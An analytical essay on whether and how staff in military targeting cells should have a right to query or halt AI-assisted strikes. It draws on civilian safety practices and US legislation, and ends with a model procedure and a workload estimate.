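Offshore rigs, car plants and hospitals have procedures of the kind the treaty lacks. Nobody appears to have published a proposal to use any of them in a targeting cell, though a few people have come close.

A writer on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, describes a commander who has 90 seconds to approve a strike that AI has recommended, and a lawyer who has 30 seconds to advise. The writer suggests that the operator read out the recommendation, its confidence level, the model's name and the data source, and that the commander acknowledge each one. This is close to a surgical time-out. Staff who distrusted the data behind the software could also flag a target, but the flag "does not stop the strike" and only changes the paperwork and the review afterwards.

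In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Foreign Policy In Focus, 2026), Brian Hudson wants Congress to require the temporary suspension of a targeting system after credible evidence of grave civilian harm. A suspension might protect people from later strikes, but it would come too late for those already harmed.

*Examination of the Applicability of Crew Resource Management Training Concepts*, an older study listed by the bookseller AbeBooks, found that this aviation training would suit the team that handles urgent targets in an air operations centre. According to the description on IberLibro, it deals with an April 1994 accident in which two American fighter pilots mistakenly shot down two US Army helicopters, killing 26 people. The study traced part of the problem to errors in the headquarters above the pilots. This training teaches people to speak up, but it doesn't give them the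 power to stop a strike.

Proposals for AI developers have borrowed most directly from these practices. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) cites the andon cord as a way to share the power to shut down a model already in use. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites both the cord and stop-work authority, and argues that even a junior researcher should be able to halt a model's training immediately.

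Anyone comparing a targeting cell with a rig, a factory and an operating room therefore has to assemble the comparison piece by piece. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), a paper on military robots, offers a starting point. It separates civilian knowledge that armed forces can use almost unchanged from knowledge that fails under military conditions. It names three things that set military work apart: people intend to do harm, a thinking opponent tries to stop them, and each side tries to decide faster than the other.

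### How the settings differ

| | Offshore rig | Assembly line | Operating room | Targeting cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who an error hurts | Often the caller | The car's buyer | The patient in the room | Usually a distant stranger |
| What the caller sees | The hazard itself | The part in her hands | Patient, skin mark, scans | A screen |
| When an error comes to light | On inspection, or in an accident | Often within minutes | Often within days | Months later, or never |
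| What delay costs | Money | Money | Usually a few minutes | Anything from nothing to lives |
| Opponent | None | None | None | Adapts |
| Force of orders | Employment | Employment | Employment and professional rank | Criminal law |

A deckhand who stops a crane lift may be saving his own life, but an analyst is usually protecting people she will never meet, so she lacks the strongest motive for using stop-work authority. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of who may halt dangerous systems, describes a case where only a stranger was at risk. In February 2026 a man fell on an escalator near Boston and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the stop button, and he died ten days later. The andon cord is a better model here because Toyota's workers also protect strangers. Toyota gets them to pull it by sending help quickly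 and not blaming them.

Perez explains that anyone may press an escalator's stop button because the hazard is clear, recognising it takes no expertise, and stopping is generally safe. The hazard is seldom that clear to an intelligence analyst. Voss (2025), an intelligence officer in the US Air Force Reserve, points out in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* that an image is a snapshot that cannot show the inside of a building, and that drone video can miss whatever lies outside the frame. Just Security describes two strikes on civilian cars whose occupants had been loading what turned out to be jugs of water.

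Stop-work authority works best when a worker can point at a hazard, such as a frayed sling. A targeting cell works mostly from images and other records, so the surgical time-out, in which people compare several records before anyone cuts, suits it better. But the time-out's flaw carries over too, because a targeting cell can agree on an old image just as a surgical team can agree on a form that the clinic filled in wrongly.

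Assembly workers often learn within minutes that a part was wrong, but people who strike the wrong building may never find out. *"Mistakes" in War* (2024), a study of American counterterrorism strikes, found that errors were far more common than officials generally acknowledged and that the system did too little to learn from them. Even an insider may struggle to get an answer. Dean Korsak, an Air Force lieutenant colonel who has since retired, pressed his chain of command to investigate a deadly 2019 strike in Syria, according to Task & Purpose. Slow discovery weakens the andon cord more than the other two models, because Toyota uses each pull to find a cause and remove it, and an analyst who lets a bad target through may not know there is an error to trace.

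In a targeting cell, the consequences of delay vary so much between strikes that no single civilian rule can fit them all. The andon cord's grace period is useful because staff could work on a doubt while the aircraft was still flying. If the doubt remained when the aircraft was due to release its weapon, the strike would stop, as Toyota's line does at a fixed position.

A targeting cell, unlike any of the civilian trades, faces an enemy who can move, hide, provoke a halt, or jam the link used to order one. Hepworth and colleagues warn that any control that depends on a continuous, high-capacity link is vulnerable to interference. This is a problem for all three models, but least for the time-out, because a cell can hold one before take-off without a link to the aircraft.

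The last difference is legal. In the American forces, disobeying a lawful order is a crime, and military courts normally presume that an order was lawful. An order can also create a right to halt a strike, just as a sailor who suspends flight operations is using authority that his superiors gave him. But a commander who grants that right could order an analyst to withdraw her halt, whereas a rig manager can't lawfully cancel a deckhand's stop-work authority, because it comes from a federal rule. A targeting cell's halt right would be closest to stop-work authority if it came from somebody senior to the person who approves the strike.

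### The case against

A car plant that stops its line can build the next car a minute late, but pausing a strike may mean losing the target permanently. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers and drove off before American forces could strike, so the launchers could fire again (Global Security Review, *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*). General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then commander of North American air defence, told the Senate in 2020 that people should move from taking part in each automated decision to supervising it, so that forces could act at "the speed of relevance" (quoted in DiNapoli, 2026, *The End of the Loop*).

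David Deptula, the retired general who was the principal attack planner for the 1991 air campaign, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that getting a target in Syria approved could take over 45 days in 2015 (*Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*). He blamed restrictions that put some targets off limits unless planners were completely certain of causing no collateral damage. A right to halt strikes would add another safeguard. Each safeguard can look reasonable on its own, but the enemy keeps using the target while planners wait.

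Halting a strike can also lead to civilian deaths. In *Airstrikes, Civilian Casualties, and the Role of JAGs in the Targeting Process*, Huntley (2022) draws on his years as a Navy lawyer advising special operations task forces. He begins with a scene from the film *Eye in the Sky*, in which a commander has lost her view of two suicide bombers preparing an attack while a young girl is just outside their building. Halting the strike might save the girl but let the bombers reach their targets. The people they killed would also be strangers, whom nobody in the operations centre had seen on a screen.

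Huntley warns that when friendly troops are under fire, delay may mean the deaths of American personnel. A mistaken halt could leave a platoon without air support, a risk that does not arise when a worker stops an assembly line by mistake.

A halt right would also conflict with unity of command, the principle that one person directs and answers for an operation. Huntley insists that the final targeting decision belongs to the commander alone and that even the lawyer has no veto. Australian doctrine, as Hepworth and colleagues describe it, gives a commander responsibility, authority and accountability together. An analyst with a halt right would hold part of that authority, but the commander would still answer for a launcher that escaped because of the halt.

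A large war would add to the pressure to strike faster. JAPCC's *Redesigning NATO’s Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict* describes a NATO system that can develop and strike only a few targets a day. It calls for initiative and for delegating authority to the lowest appropriate level. Letting everyone in a cell stop a strike might make it even harder for the alliance to speed up.

The objections about time are very strong when a target is about to move or shoot. The objection about command is weaker, because a halt only suspends the commander's decision until someone with restart authority has reviewed it. Coalitions already accept a more disruptive check, the "red card", which Burak Oktenli describes in RUSI's *The Hour That Worked* (2026). It lets an allied nation's commander refuse to take part in a strike that breaks national rules. A red card belongs to a senior officer, and another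 country's aircraft might still carry out the strike, but it is a recognised right to refuse because of the target.

### The case for

Most planned targets can wait. According to Huntley, staff vet deliberate strikes over weeks or months. Deptula's 45-day figure also supports this, since a target still worth striking after that long could probably have waited another hour.

Halting a strike on such a target by mistake only delays it, whereas striking the wrong target can't be undone. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, a response to the school strike in Minab, law professor Crootof (2026) writes that Americans cannot undo what their forces did. She wants the military to learn from high-risk industries how to fit AI into decisions that people and machines make together, though she doesn't mention stop-work authority or the andon cord.

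She also disputes the idea that care and effectiveness conflict. Experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. Special operations missions succeeded more often as they harmed civilians less often. Better intelligence could explain both trends, so they don't prove that caution wins battles, but they are hard to reconcile with the view that every safeguard makes missions less likely to succeed. CNA's *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (2024) extends the argument to large wars, where protecting civilians can help hold alliances together and preserve freedom of action.

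The people who know of a fact that should stop a strike are often junior. Voss quotes the Red Cross commentary on the 1977 treaty, which accepts that those who plan or decide on an attack can't have first-hand knowledge of the target and must rely on what others tell them. The commentary also says that even slight doubt obliges them to ask for more information. An analyst's halt would make that doubt impossible for them to overlook.

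Huntley's experience also supports this. He found that asking an analyst to explain why something was a lawful target helped expose gaps in the intelligence. That depended on him being on the operations floor and asking, whereas a right to halt would let the analyst start the conversation herself.

Shoker and Dorsey argue in *Testing the Limits* (2026) that if technology makes extra precautions feasible, the law may require more of a force that has it. On that view, an armed force that uses AI to save hours of staff work can't use all that time to strike more targets. It could give some of it to an analyst who wants another look.

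Both sides could accept most of each other's facts. They disagree about how often a halt would be right and how much harm a wrong one would do, and the answers depend heavily on the kind of strike.

### Planned strikes

The case for a right to halt a strike is strongest here. Oktenli compares two American operations against Iran. In June 2025, seven B-2 bombers dropped 14 very large bombs on two nuclear sites. Planners had spent years testing the weapon and matching it to its targets. In February 2026, on the first day of a much larger campaign, a Tomahawk missile hit a school in Minab and killed at least 156 people, most of them children. Preliminary findings suggest that the targeting data was about nine years old and dated from when the building belonged to a neighbouring military compound.

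Oktenli blames the speed of AI-assisted targeting for leaving no time to check the data, but this is only partly convincing. Many of the first day's targets had long been on Central Command's list, so if the compound was among them, staff had plenty of chances to recheck it before the war. Hudson points out that the school had a public website and was visible in satellite imagery.

Oktenli's better point is that no step required anyone to ask whether nine-year-old data was still accurate. He accepts that a few nuclear sites that have been watched for years are easier to strike accurately than a long list of targets, and that no military can plan every operation in detail. But someone can check the age of the information in either case.

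The right to halt a strike might not have saved the school on its own, because nobody can halt a strike over a fact they haven't noticed. A scheduled check on the age of the evidence, modelled on the surgical time-out, would have given somebody a reason to look. That person, however junior, could then have used the right to halt the strike because of what they found. For planned strikes, the two civilian practices work better together than alone.

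Planned strikes become riskier to halt as they proceed, though. The 2025 raid combined the bombers with a decoy flight and missiles from a submarine. Holding back one bomber over Iran could have put its crew in danger or wasted the surprise.

### Dynamic strikes

Dynamic strikes involve more errors and allow less time. Huntley notes that mistakes that kill civilians are more likely in dynamic and self-defence strikes than in deliberate ones. He also says that the vast majority of American targeting in the two decades before 2022 was dynamic.

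But "dynamic" targets include both a car that a drone can follow all afternoon and a missile launcher about to disappear into a tunnel. If the drone can keep watching the car, a halt uses some extra fuel, and another hour of video may settle the doubt. An ordinary right to halt, like the one offshore workers have, would suit that case well.

An andon-style call for help suits the launcher case better, because the analyst can raise her doubt and have a colleague check it while the aircraft closes in. If nobody answered in time, the line at Toyota's Kentucky plant would stop, but a commander watching the launcher would reasonably want the strike to go ahead. The analyst could then give a warning but could not halt the strike.

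Quicker checks could reduce the number of these cases. Shoker and Dorsey cite a Pentagon report on an Army exercise in which an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian surroundings by 97%. They argue that saving time is not the same as improving accuracy. Even so, a two-minute check could make a halt practical where an hour-long one could not.

### Self-defence

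The case for a right to halt a strike is weakest when troops are under attack. Those troops usually know more about the danger than a distant analyst does, and any delay endangers them. Huntley explains that the highest-ranking person on the ground may be able to call in a strike that would otherwise need a general's approval, and that such strikes often go ahead without a formal estimate of civilian harm. The controller and the aircrew can still abort. Letting everyone in a distant operations centre stop the strike as well would probably do more harm than good.

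But commanders use the term "self-defence" much more broadly, to include strikes on people who have shown "hostile intent" without firing. Huntley discusses a New York Times report in which a former officer said that a car driving miles from friendly forces could sometimes count. He would have wanted more intelligence first, such as evidence that the car had just left a known bomb factory. In *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, Marguiles (2025) concludes that some American units relied too heavily on self-defence claims, which let them avoid the limits on deliberate strikes.

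American forces may also strike to protect partner forces. Huntley singles out these strikes in Syria as especially risky for civilians, because often no Americans were on the spot to check the partners' reports. In 2019, American forces supporting partners under attack by the Islamic State killed dozens of women and children, according to *Mistakes in War*.

A sincere belief in an imminent attack can also be wrong. Crootof recalls the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian passenger plane in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's combat system had labelled the plane a fighter, and the crew trusted the label despite data that contradicted it. They had very little time, so a right to halt the strike might not have helped, but somebody pointing out the contradiction might have.

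A self-defence exemption should therefore depend on whether people are under fire or about to be, not on what the unit calls the strike. If calling a strike self-defence were enough to suspend the right to halt it, units that already overuse the label would have another reason to do so.

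## Writing the procedure: who may halt, when, on what grounds, and who restarts

Before anyone can halt a strike, a headquarters has to write an order that specifies who may call a halt, what happens next and who is protected. The self-defence exemption would be one clause in that order.

None of the military AI bills compared in Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) appears to create a right to halt strikes, although several deal with parts of one. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved some of these bills' ideas as part of the annual defence bill. That bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's had only got through committee (Cooper and Burke,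 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

### Who may halt a strike

The widest option gives the right to halt a strike to everyone who can see the target folder or the live picture, including contractors and aircrew. A narrower option limits it to a few named roles, such as the intelligence analyst and the lawyer. People in those roles know how to read the evidence, whereas a clerk who thinks a blurred shape is a school bus may easily be wrong.

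But restricting the right to call a halt makes less sense in a cell of 20 people, like the one Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe. If only four of them have that right, the person who notices the food trucks will probably not be one of them. A small cell has good reason to let everybody call a halt and have someone better qualified check the doubt afterwards.

The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced by Kirsten Gillibrand, would require that somebody accountable for each high-consequence AI tool have the "authority and practical ability" to pause or override it. "Practical ability" is a useful addition, because the authority to halt a strike does little good if the person holding it cannot reach the crew. However, the bill gives this power to the accountable decision-makers, who could generally stop a strike anyway.

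The Senate defence bill would also require staff to be trained on their ability to question, override or disengage an AI system's outputs, according to Just Security. That training might help an analyst reject a bad target nomination, but it wouldn't let her stop a strike her commander has already approved.

### Automatic blocks

Software could also hold back a target. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes Palantir's Collateral Concern Check, which makes operators search for places such as schools, hospitals and homes within a customer-chosen distance of a proposed target. The check always searches the global no-strike list, and the customer chooses what other data to search and how many times to run the check. Because the no-strike list can be out of date, Palantir suggests adding phone locations, or recent photos and videos from social media and aid groups.

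An automatic block would go further. If nobody had confirmed the warehouse's use in the past 30 days, or if the search found a clinic next door, the software would not pass the target to the approver until a person had dealt with the problem.

Adam Schiff's U.S. Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, applies a similar idea to weapon systems that use AI to generate or recommend targets. If a system can't complete an engagement within the time, area and set of targets that people have specified, it must stop the engagement until the operator and commander have evaluated the problem. The system must also give operators timely feedback on the quality and sufficiency of its data.

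A software block doesn't depend on anyone having the nerve to halt a strike, and it applies as strictly to the last target of a long night as to the first. If the folder for the Minab compound recorded the age of its data, a 30-day limit would have flagged the compound. But software can only apply rules that somebody thought of in advance. It may also treat a target as up to date because of a new image that nobody has looked at, so the limit should run from the last time a person confirmed what the building was for.

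Commanders could avoid most blocks by choosing a tiny search radius, so a higher headquarters should set the radius. Software also shouldn't be able to lift a block. In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow, according to Just Security. Today's models are probably much better, but lifting a block by mistake could kill people, while a mistaken block wastes only a few minutes.

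### When to pause

A planned strike needs both a scheduled pause and an open right to halt, but the best time for the pause is less clear. Just before approval, acting on a doubt requires only paperwork, but the evidence may be three days older by the time the aircraft arrives. Just before take-off, the evidence is fresher, but more people have committed themselves to the strike. A cell could hold the full pause before approval, then ask only whether anyone has seen anything new before take-off.

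At the Iran campaign's pace of about 340 targets a day, a two-minute pause for each target would take more than 11 hours of talking a day. Several teams could share that work, but it would still take significant time. Critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their concern is valid if a cell can't spare two minutes for a target.

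Just Security questions whether people have meaningful control if they approve only the final output without examining the data and assumptions behind it. The team should therefore use the pause to review the evidence. One person could read out the date of the newest image, another the building's use and how the cell knows it, and a third the nearest protected site. Each should read an entry that a colleague made, so that at least two people have looked at every entry.

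The open right would run from nomination until the last moment when somebody can still stop or divert the weapon.

### Grounds

If any doubt is grounds for a halt, the person calling it doesn't have to argue about whether her worry qualifies. Pilots in mock battles already have nearly that much freedom to call a halt. A commander might object that every strike involves some doubt.

A short list of grounds also makes halting easier, because saying "old imagery" takes less nerve than explaining a hunch. The gas workers found stopping easier when they could cite a written policy. With a specific ground, the responder also knows what to check. Gillibrand's U.S. Senate bill would require clear procedures for overriding a tool, including the circumstances that call for it, and the list could supply those circumstances.

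Old imagery is an obvious ground for halting a strike, but the age limit should depend on the target. It should be shorter for a warehouse, which can change tenants in a week, than for a bridge, which will still be a bridge in ten years. Another ground is a conflicting source, such as an intercepted call indicating that the missile parts are somewhere else.

The software may also nominate a target without showing why. Gillibrand's bill entitles decision-makers to the information behind an important output only "to the extent technically feasible", and leaves unclear what they should do when it isn't. Making an unexplained nomination a ground for a halt would settle that, with the halt lasting at least until a person finds independent evidence for the target.

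Signs of civilians are the hardest to define because innocent behaviour can look hostile. Just Security describes two mistaken strikes on cars, one of which killed a grandmother and her three granddaughters in November 2023. They had just loaded supplies and were fleeing southern Lebanon. Staff should write down what they see, such as people loading containers, before deciding what it means.

The list of grounds should end with a general one, such as anything the caller can't reconcile with the folder. Otherwise somebody will eventually notice a mistake the list doesn't cover and have no right to stop the strike.

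### One target, one source or the whole tool

The food trucks concern one warehouse, so halting one strike is enough. But if the warehouse was targeted because an old list wrongly identified it as a military building, other targets from that list need another look. Halting those strikes one at a time would rely on somebody noticing each mistake separately.

In Foreign Policy In Focus, Brian Hudson proposes a civilian stop rule with a wider scope. It would suspend the system in comparable missions after grave civilian harm, and would also require an independent review of the data and the approval process and a public explanation of the system's role. Hudson does not want to treat every civilian death as proof of a crime.

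Hudson's model is the error budget in software engineering, an agreed level of failure for a service. When the service exceeds it, engineers stop issuing new releases until they have fixed the problem. Hudson would suspend Maven itself, possibly after a single strike, but the comparison supports a milder rule. Stopping new releases leaves the existing service running, so the equivalent for Maven would be a freeze on new features.

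Still, his low threshold, "credible evidence" of grave harm, is sensible. The Pentagon had not released a final conclusion about Minab when he wrote, and a rule that required one would have taken effect long after the 38 days of strikes had ended. But he doesn't say who would judge the evidence or which missions would count as comparable, so a commander could define "comparable" so narrowly that almost no missions would stop.

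Hudson also cites a Red Cross recommendation to retest or suspend AI systems when concerns emerge about their reliability, safety or legality. Acting on such concerns could protect people earlier than waiting until someone has been killed.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) proposes the halt with the widest scope. It calls for states to impose an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until they have put rules and guarantees in place.

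Suspending a tool is much more disruptive than halting a strike. Twenty people can't do the work of 2,000 without it, so the pace of the campaign would fall sharply. Supporters of a suspension may want that, but it could also deprive troops of strikes they need. Gillibrand's bill would at least require fallback procedures before a tool goes into use.

Congress is moving towards wider oversight of these tools, but not automatic suspension. The House bill would extend the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, last updated in 2023, to software that influences decisions about force. An expert quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* takes this to mean that the strike-planning tools used in Iran would need some kind of governance.

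A mistaken halt does more damage as its scope widens, so only more senior people should be able to order wider halts. An analyst could halt one target, a duty officer could briefly hold others from the same source, and a higher headquarters could suspend the tool.

### A call with two stages

If the analyst's only option is a call that stops the strike, she may wait until she is nearly certain, and by then it may be too late. A two-stage call, modelled on the andon cord, lets her ask for help first and stops the strike only if she still has doubts at a set time.

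The second stage, the halt, should follow automatically from the analyst's question. If she has to speak again to trigger it, she needs courage twice, and the second time a busy officer may be standing at her desk. She should also be able to skip the first stage and call a halt directly when time is short.

The cut-off for ordering a halt depends on how long it takes to reach the crew. If the planned release is at 10:20 and a message takes two minutes to get through, the cut-off is 10:18. An analyst who calls at 10:00 leaves 18 minutes for checking, but one who calls at 10:17 leaves only one minute, so she should halt the strike without waiting for a check.

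Inside the cell, "query" and "halt" would be clearer than "hold", because "hold fire" already has a different meaning in air defence. This assumes nobody in the cell already uses either word for something else. The controller could then use the existing call "abort" to stop the crew.

### Who answers, and what silence means

The approver is a poor choice to answer a query because he is busy and has already decided that the target is valid. A duty responder would do better, if the cell gives that person access to fresh imagery and no other job. On a busy shift, the cell may need two responders.

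Under Schiff's U.S. Senate bill, testing "may include" whether operators have enough time to use their judgement and can reject or challenge a recommendation, but these checks are optional. According to Just Security, the bills don't specify how much time is enough. An order could set a minimum by requiring the responder to acknowledge a query within a minute and keep working on it until the cut-off.

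If nobody answers a call to halt, the strike must either stop or go ahead by default. Stopping protects the caller from a responder who is slow, absent or hoping the problem will go away, while going ahead protects the mission when the target is about to disappear.

In Air & Space Forces Magazine, David Deptula gives an example of the harm waiting can do. Early in the Afghan war, a four-star general had to approve every bomb, and restrictive rules led American forces to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. He asks how many people died as a result.

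Houston Cantwell, a retired brigadier general, tells a different story in the same article. In 2010 he was flying one of two F-16s escorting an Army convoy that came under fire from buildings in an Afghan town. The rules allowed him to bomb the buildings, but he and his wingman feared for the civilians nearby and could see that the enemy fire wasn't doing much damage. A gunship better suited to the job arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions.

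The two stories suggest that the general rule should depend on whether a strike can wait, though neither can settle it. Cantwell could wait because the troops were not being killed and, like the water utility crews, he could hand over the work, in his case to another aircraft. Most planned strikes can also wait, so silence should mean stop for them, but it should mean proceed when a missile launcher is about to enter a tunnel. Before the mission, the approver should record which rule applies, because nobody will decide that calmly with four minutes left.

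Under Schiff's bill, an unmanned weapon that loses its radio link may not pick new targets on its own. It could apparently still strike a target a person had already selected, so the analyst's halt might never reach it. For planned strikes, a stricter rule could require the crew or weapon to obtain a final clearance shortly before release. But an enemy could then prevent strikes by jamming the link, so this rule probably suits only targets near civilians.

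### Who restarts, and on what evidence

An officer who did not approve the strike is a better choice to lift a halt than the approver or the analyst who called it, on the same principle as the offshore ultimate work authority. The approver could just repeat the decision that the analyst questioned. If only the analyst could lift the halt, as with the gunfire command "check firing", everybody would know whom to pressure. The officer would decide only whether to lift the halt, and the commander would still decide whether to strike.

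A restart should require new evidence. Otherwise, the officer could reread the folder that worried the analyst and declare it convincing. The new evidence might be a drone image taken after her call, or an older report missing from the folder. It must also address her particular doubt. Further proof that the warehouse holds missile parts doesn't establish whether the people outside are civilians, or whether the expected harm to them is acceptable.

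Schiff's bill has a comparable requirement for a system that has stopped because it couldn't stay within its limits. People must assess what went wrong and recommend changes before the system starts preparing to engage again.

Sometimes waiting for evidence would get people killed. The offshore rule in the eCFR lets the person with ultimate work authority take whatever action they judge most effective in an emergency. A cell could allow something similar, as long as the officer records the decision as an override and gives a reason.

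The offshore rule requires a written record of the decision to resume work, but a cell should log the halt too. Otherwise nobody can later compare the halts with what turned out to be at the target. The log should include the time, the reason for the halt, the checks made, the evidence for restarting and the name of the officer who restarted the strike. It could give the role of the person who called the halt and keep her name in a separate file.

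The Senate defence bill would create a repository for failures of military AI, according to Just Security. A strike that an analyst stopped in time might not count as a failure, so the order should require the cell to report it to the repository anyway.

### Protecting the caller

American military law makes it difficult to promise the analyst that she won't be punished. If her commander ordered her to withdraw the halt and pass on the coordinates, she could safely refuse only if the order were unlawful. Orders are presumed lawful unless they are obviously criminal, such as an order to shoot prisoners, and an order to strike a building that may or may not be a food depot is far less clearly unlawful.

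So the procedure should never require her to disobey anyone. Once she has called a halt, only the restart authority should be able to lift it. If her commander orders her to pass on the coordinates, she can obey, and the strike stays halted.

A general could strengthen the procedure by issuing it as a lawful general order. Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the military's criminal law, makes violating such an order a crime. An approver who went ahead despite a halt would then be the one breaking the law. The order would have to be worded as a clear command, because courts might not punish violations of general guidance.

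The procedure needs to address reprisals separately. The Military Whistleblower Protection Act prohibits unfavourable personnel actions against service members for certain reports, including reports to their own chain of command. But the member must reasonably believe that her report discloses evidence of wrongdoing or of a specific danger to public health or safety. An analyst who sees trucks she can't explain isn't accusing anyone of wrongdoing, and it is unclear whether people near a target abroad count as the public. The Act would therefore protect her least when her doubt is vague, which is when she most needs protection. It also covers only service members, so civilian staff and contractors depend on other laws.

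The order should protect anyone who calls a halt in good faith, even if they are mistaken. Somebody outside that person's chain of command could review any poor evaluation or unwanted transfer they receive in the following year. Offshore operators must post a notice explaining how to report unsafe conditions, and a strike cell could post a similar one with the inspector general's contact details.

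Offshore workers have a duty as well as a right to stop work, but it is less clear whether the analyst should have both. A duty would let her tell an angry colonel that she had no choice, but it would also make it easier to blame her for not halting a strike that went badly. A right alone is safer for her, with the duties falling on the people who have to respond.

### A model procedure

This procedure is this reference's own construction, and its time limits are only illustrations.

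1. Anyone who can see a target's folder or the live picture may query or halt a strike, whatever their rank or employer.
2. The software withholds a target from the approver if nobody has confirmed its use within 30 days, or if a search finds a protected site within the set radius. Only a person may lift this block. Higher headquarters sets both limits.
3. Before approval, staff read out the date of the newest evidence, the target's use, the reason for the nomination and the nearest protected site. Each person reads a colleague's entry. Before take-off, the team asks whether anyone has seen anything new.
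4. Grounds are old evidence, an unexplained nomination, a conflicting source, signs of civilians, or anything else the caller cannot reconcile with the folder. The caller needs no proof.
5. "Query" brings the duty responder while the mission continues. "Halt" stops the strike immediately. A query becomes a halt at the cut-off unless the caller has withdrawn it freely.
6. The responder has no other job, acknowledges within one minute, and may hold other targets from the same source for 12 hours. Only higher headquarters may suspend a tool.
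7. The approver may mark a target as fleeting before the mission, with a written reason. Calls on that target are then warnings. When people are under fire or about to be, only the controller and aircrew may stop a strike.
8. An officer who did not approve the strike may lift a halt on new evidence that answers the caller's doubt. If waiting would endanger lives, that officer may lift it without such evidence and must log an override.
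9. The cell logs every query, halt, answer and restart.
10. Nobody may penalise an honest call or order a caller to withdraw one.

The procedure might work like this for the warehouse at the edge of the port. Maven nominated it because its deliveries resembled those at known missile depots. The software blocked the target because nobody had confirmed the building's use in 41 days. An analyst checked a newer image, found nothing odd and lifted the block. Nobody objected at either pause. The aircraft is now on its way. Release is planned for 10:20, and the cut-off is 10:18.

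| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The analyst opens this morning's image and sees food trucks and a queue of about 60 people. She says "query", the target number and "signs of civilians". |
| 10:01 | The responder acknowledges. The controller warns the crew that a halt may follow. |
| 10:03 | The responder asks for a drone that is ten minutes away and for the latest list of food distribution points. |
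| 10:07 | The collateral damage analyst finds that her estimate assumed an empty yard. |
| 10:10 | The list arrives without the warehouse on it, but it is two weeks old. The operations officer points out that soldiers eat too. |
| 10:13 | The drone shows people carrying sacks away. Some may be in uniform. |
| 10:16 | The responder asks the analyst whether this settles her doubt. She says it doesn't. |
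| 10:18 | The query becomes a halt. The controller calls "abort", and the crew circles out of range of the port's defences. |
| 10:21 | The restart authority looks at the drone video. It is new, but it doesn't show who the people are, so the halt stays. |
| 10:34 | The drone follows several of them to a block of flats, where children come out to help with the sacks. |
| 10:40 | The approver sends the aircraft to another target. The responder holds four other targets that Maven nominated for the same reason. |

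The analyst was right about the civilians, but the warehouse may still hold missile parts. That afternoon the intelligence staff find a second source confirming that it does, and the drone shows that the queue has gone. The collateral damage analyst prepares a new estimate for a night strike. On this evidence, the restart authority lifts the halt, and the approver orders a strike for 02:30, about 16 hours later than planned.

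If the morning's image had reached the analyst at 10:17, she would have had to call "halt" at once, before anyone could check the image. If the approver had marked the target as fleeting, her call would have been only a warning, and the crew could have released the bomb at 10:20 with the queue still outside.

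## How many halts to expect and how to test the right

The query about the food trucks occupied a responder and a drone for 40 minutes. A cell that handles hundreds of targets a day would get many such calls, and most would probably concern valid targets. A commander considering a halt right needs a rough idea of how many calls to expect, and later a way to tell whether the right works.

### A day of 1,000 nominations

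All the inputs to this example are assumptions:

- Software and staff nominate 1,000 targets a day, and 2% of them (20) are wrong.
- Five people review every nomination. Each notices 13% of the wrong targets and wrongly doubts 1% of the valid ones.
- The five judge independently, and any one of them can call a halt.
- Each halt takes 30 minutes to review. Two review desks work around the clock, which gives 48 hours of review a day.

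The 13% is close to the 12% per person that would explain the German surgical teams' results.

All five reviewers miss a wrong target with probability 0.87⁵, so the team catches 1 − 0.87⁵, or about 50%, of wrong targets. It also falsely halts 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%, of valid ones. At those rounded rates, the cell gets 59 halts a day, 10 right and 49 false, while the other 10 wrong targets pass.

Although the 59 halts take only 29.5 of the 48 hours, both desks will be busy a little under half the time if calls come at random, and the average wait will be about nine minutes. Real calls would probably bunch up before a large wave of strikes, so some waits would be much longer.

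If false halts doubled to 98, the total of 108 would need 54 hours of review. The desks would fall six hours further behind every day, and after a week a new halt would wait about 21 hours.

More nominations would have the same effect. GZERO Media (2026) cites the reporter Katrina Manson's account that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards. Not every processed target is nominated for a strike, but if a cell did nominate 5,000 a day at these rates, it would get 295 halts and need seven desks, and 50 wrong targets would still pass.

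### How often nominations are wrong

The 2% is the hardest input to check. The best-known published figure concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as targets. Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024) excerpts an investigation by Yuval Abraham, whose sources said the army knew Lavender made errors in about 10% of cases. One source spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no sign of a process for correcting the model while it was in use. The Israeli military replied that analysts must independently verify each target, according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. An error rate for marking people may also be a poor guide to the error rate for warehouses.

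American figures measure other things. Maven's early score of 60% on tanks, for example, was the share of tanks it identified correctly. Software could miss many tanks and still be right about nearly everything it flags.

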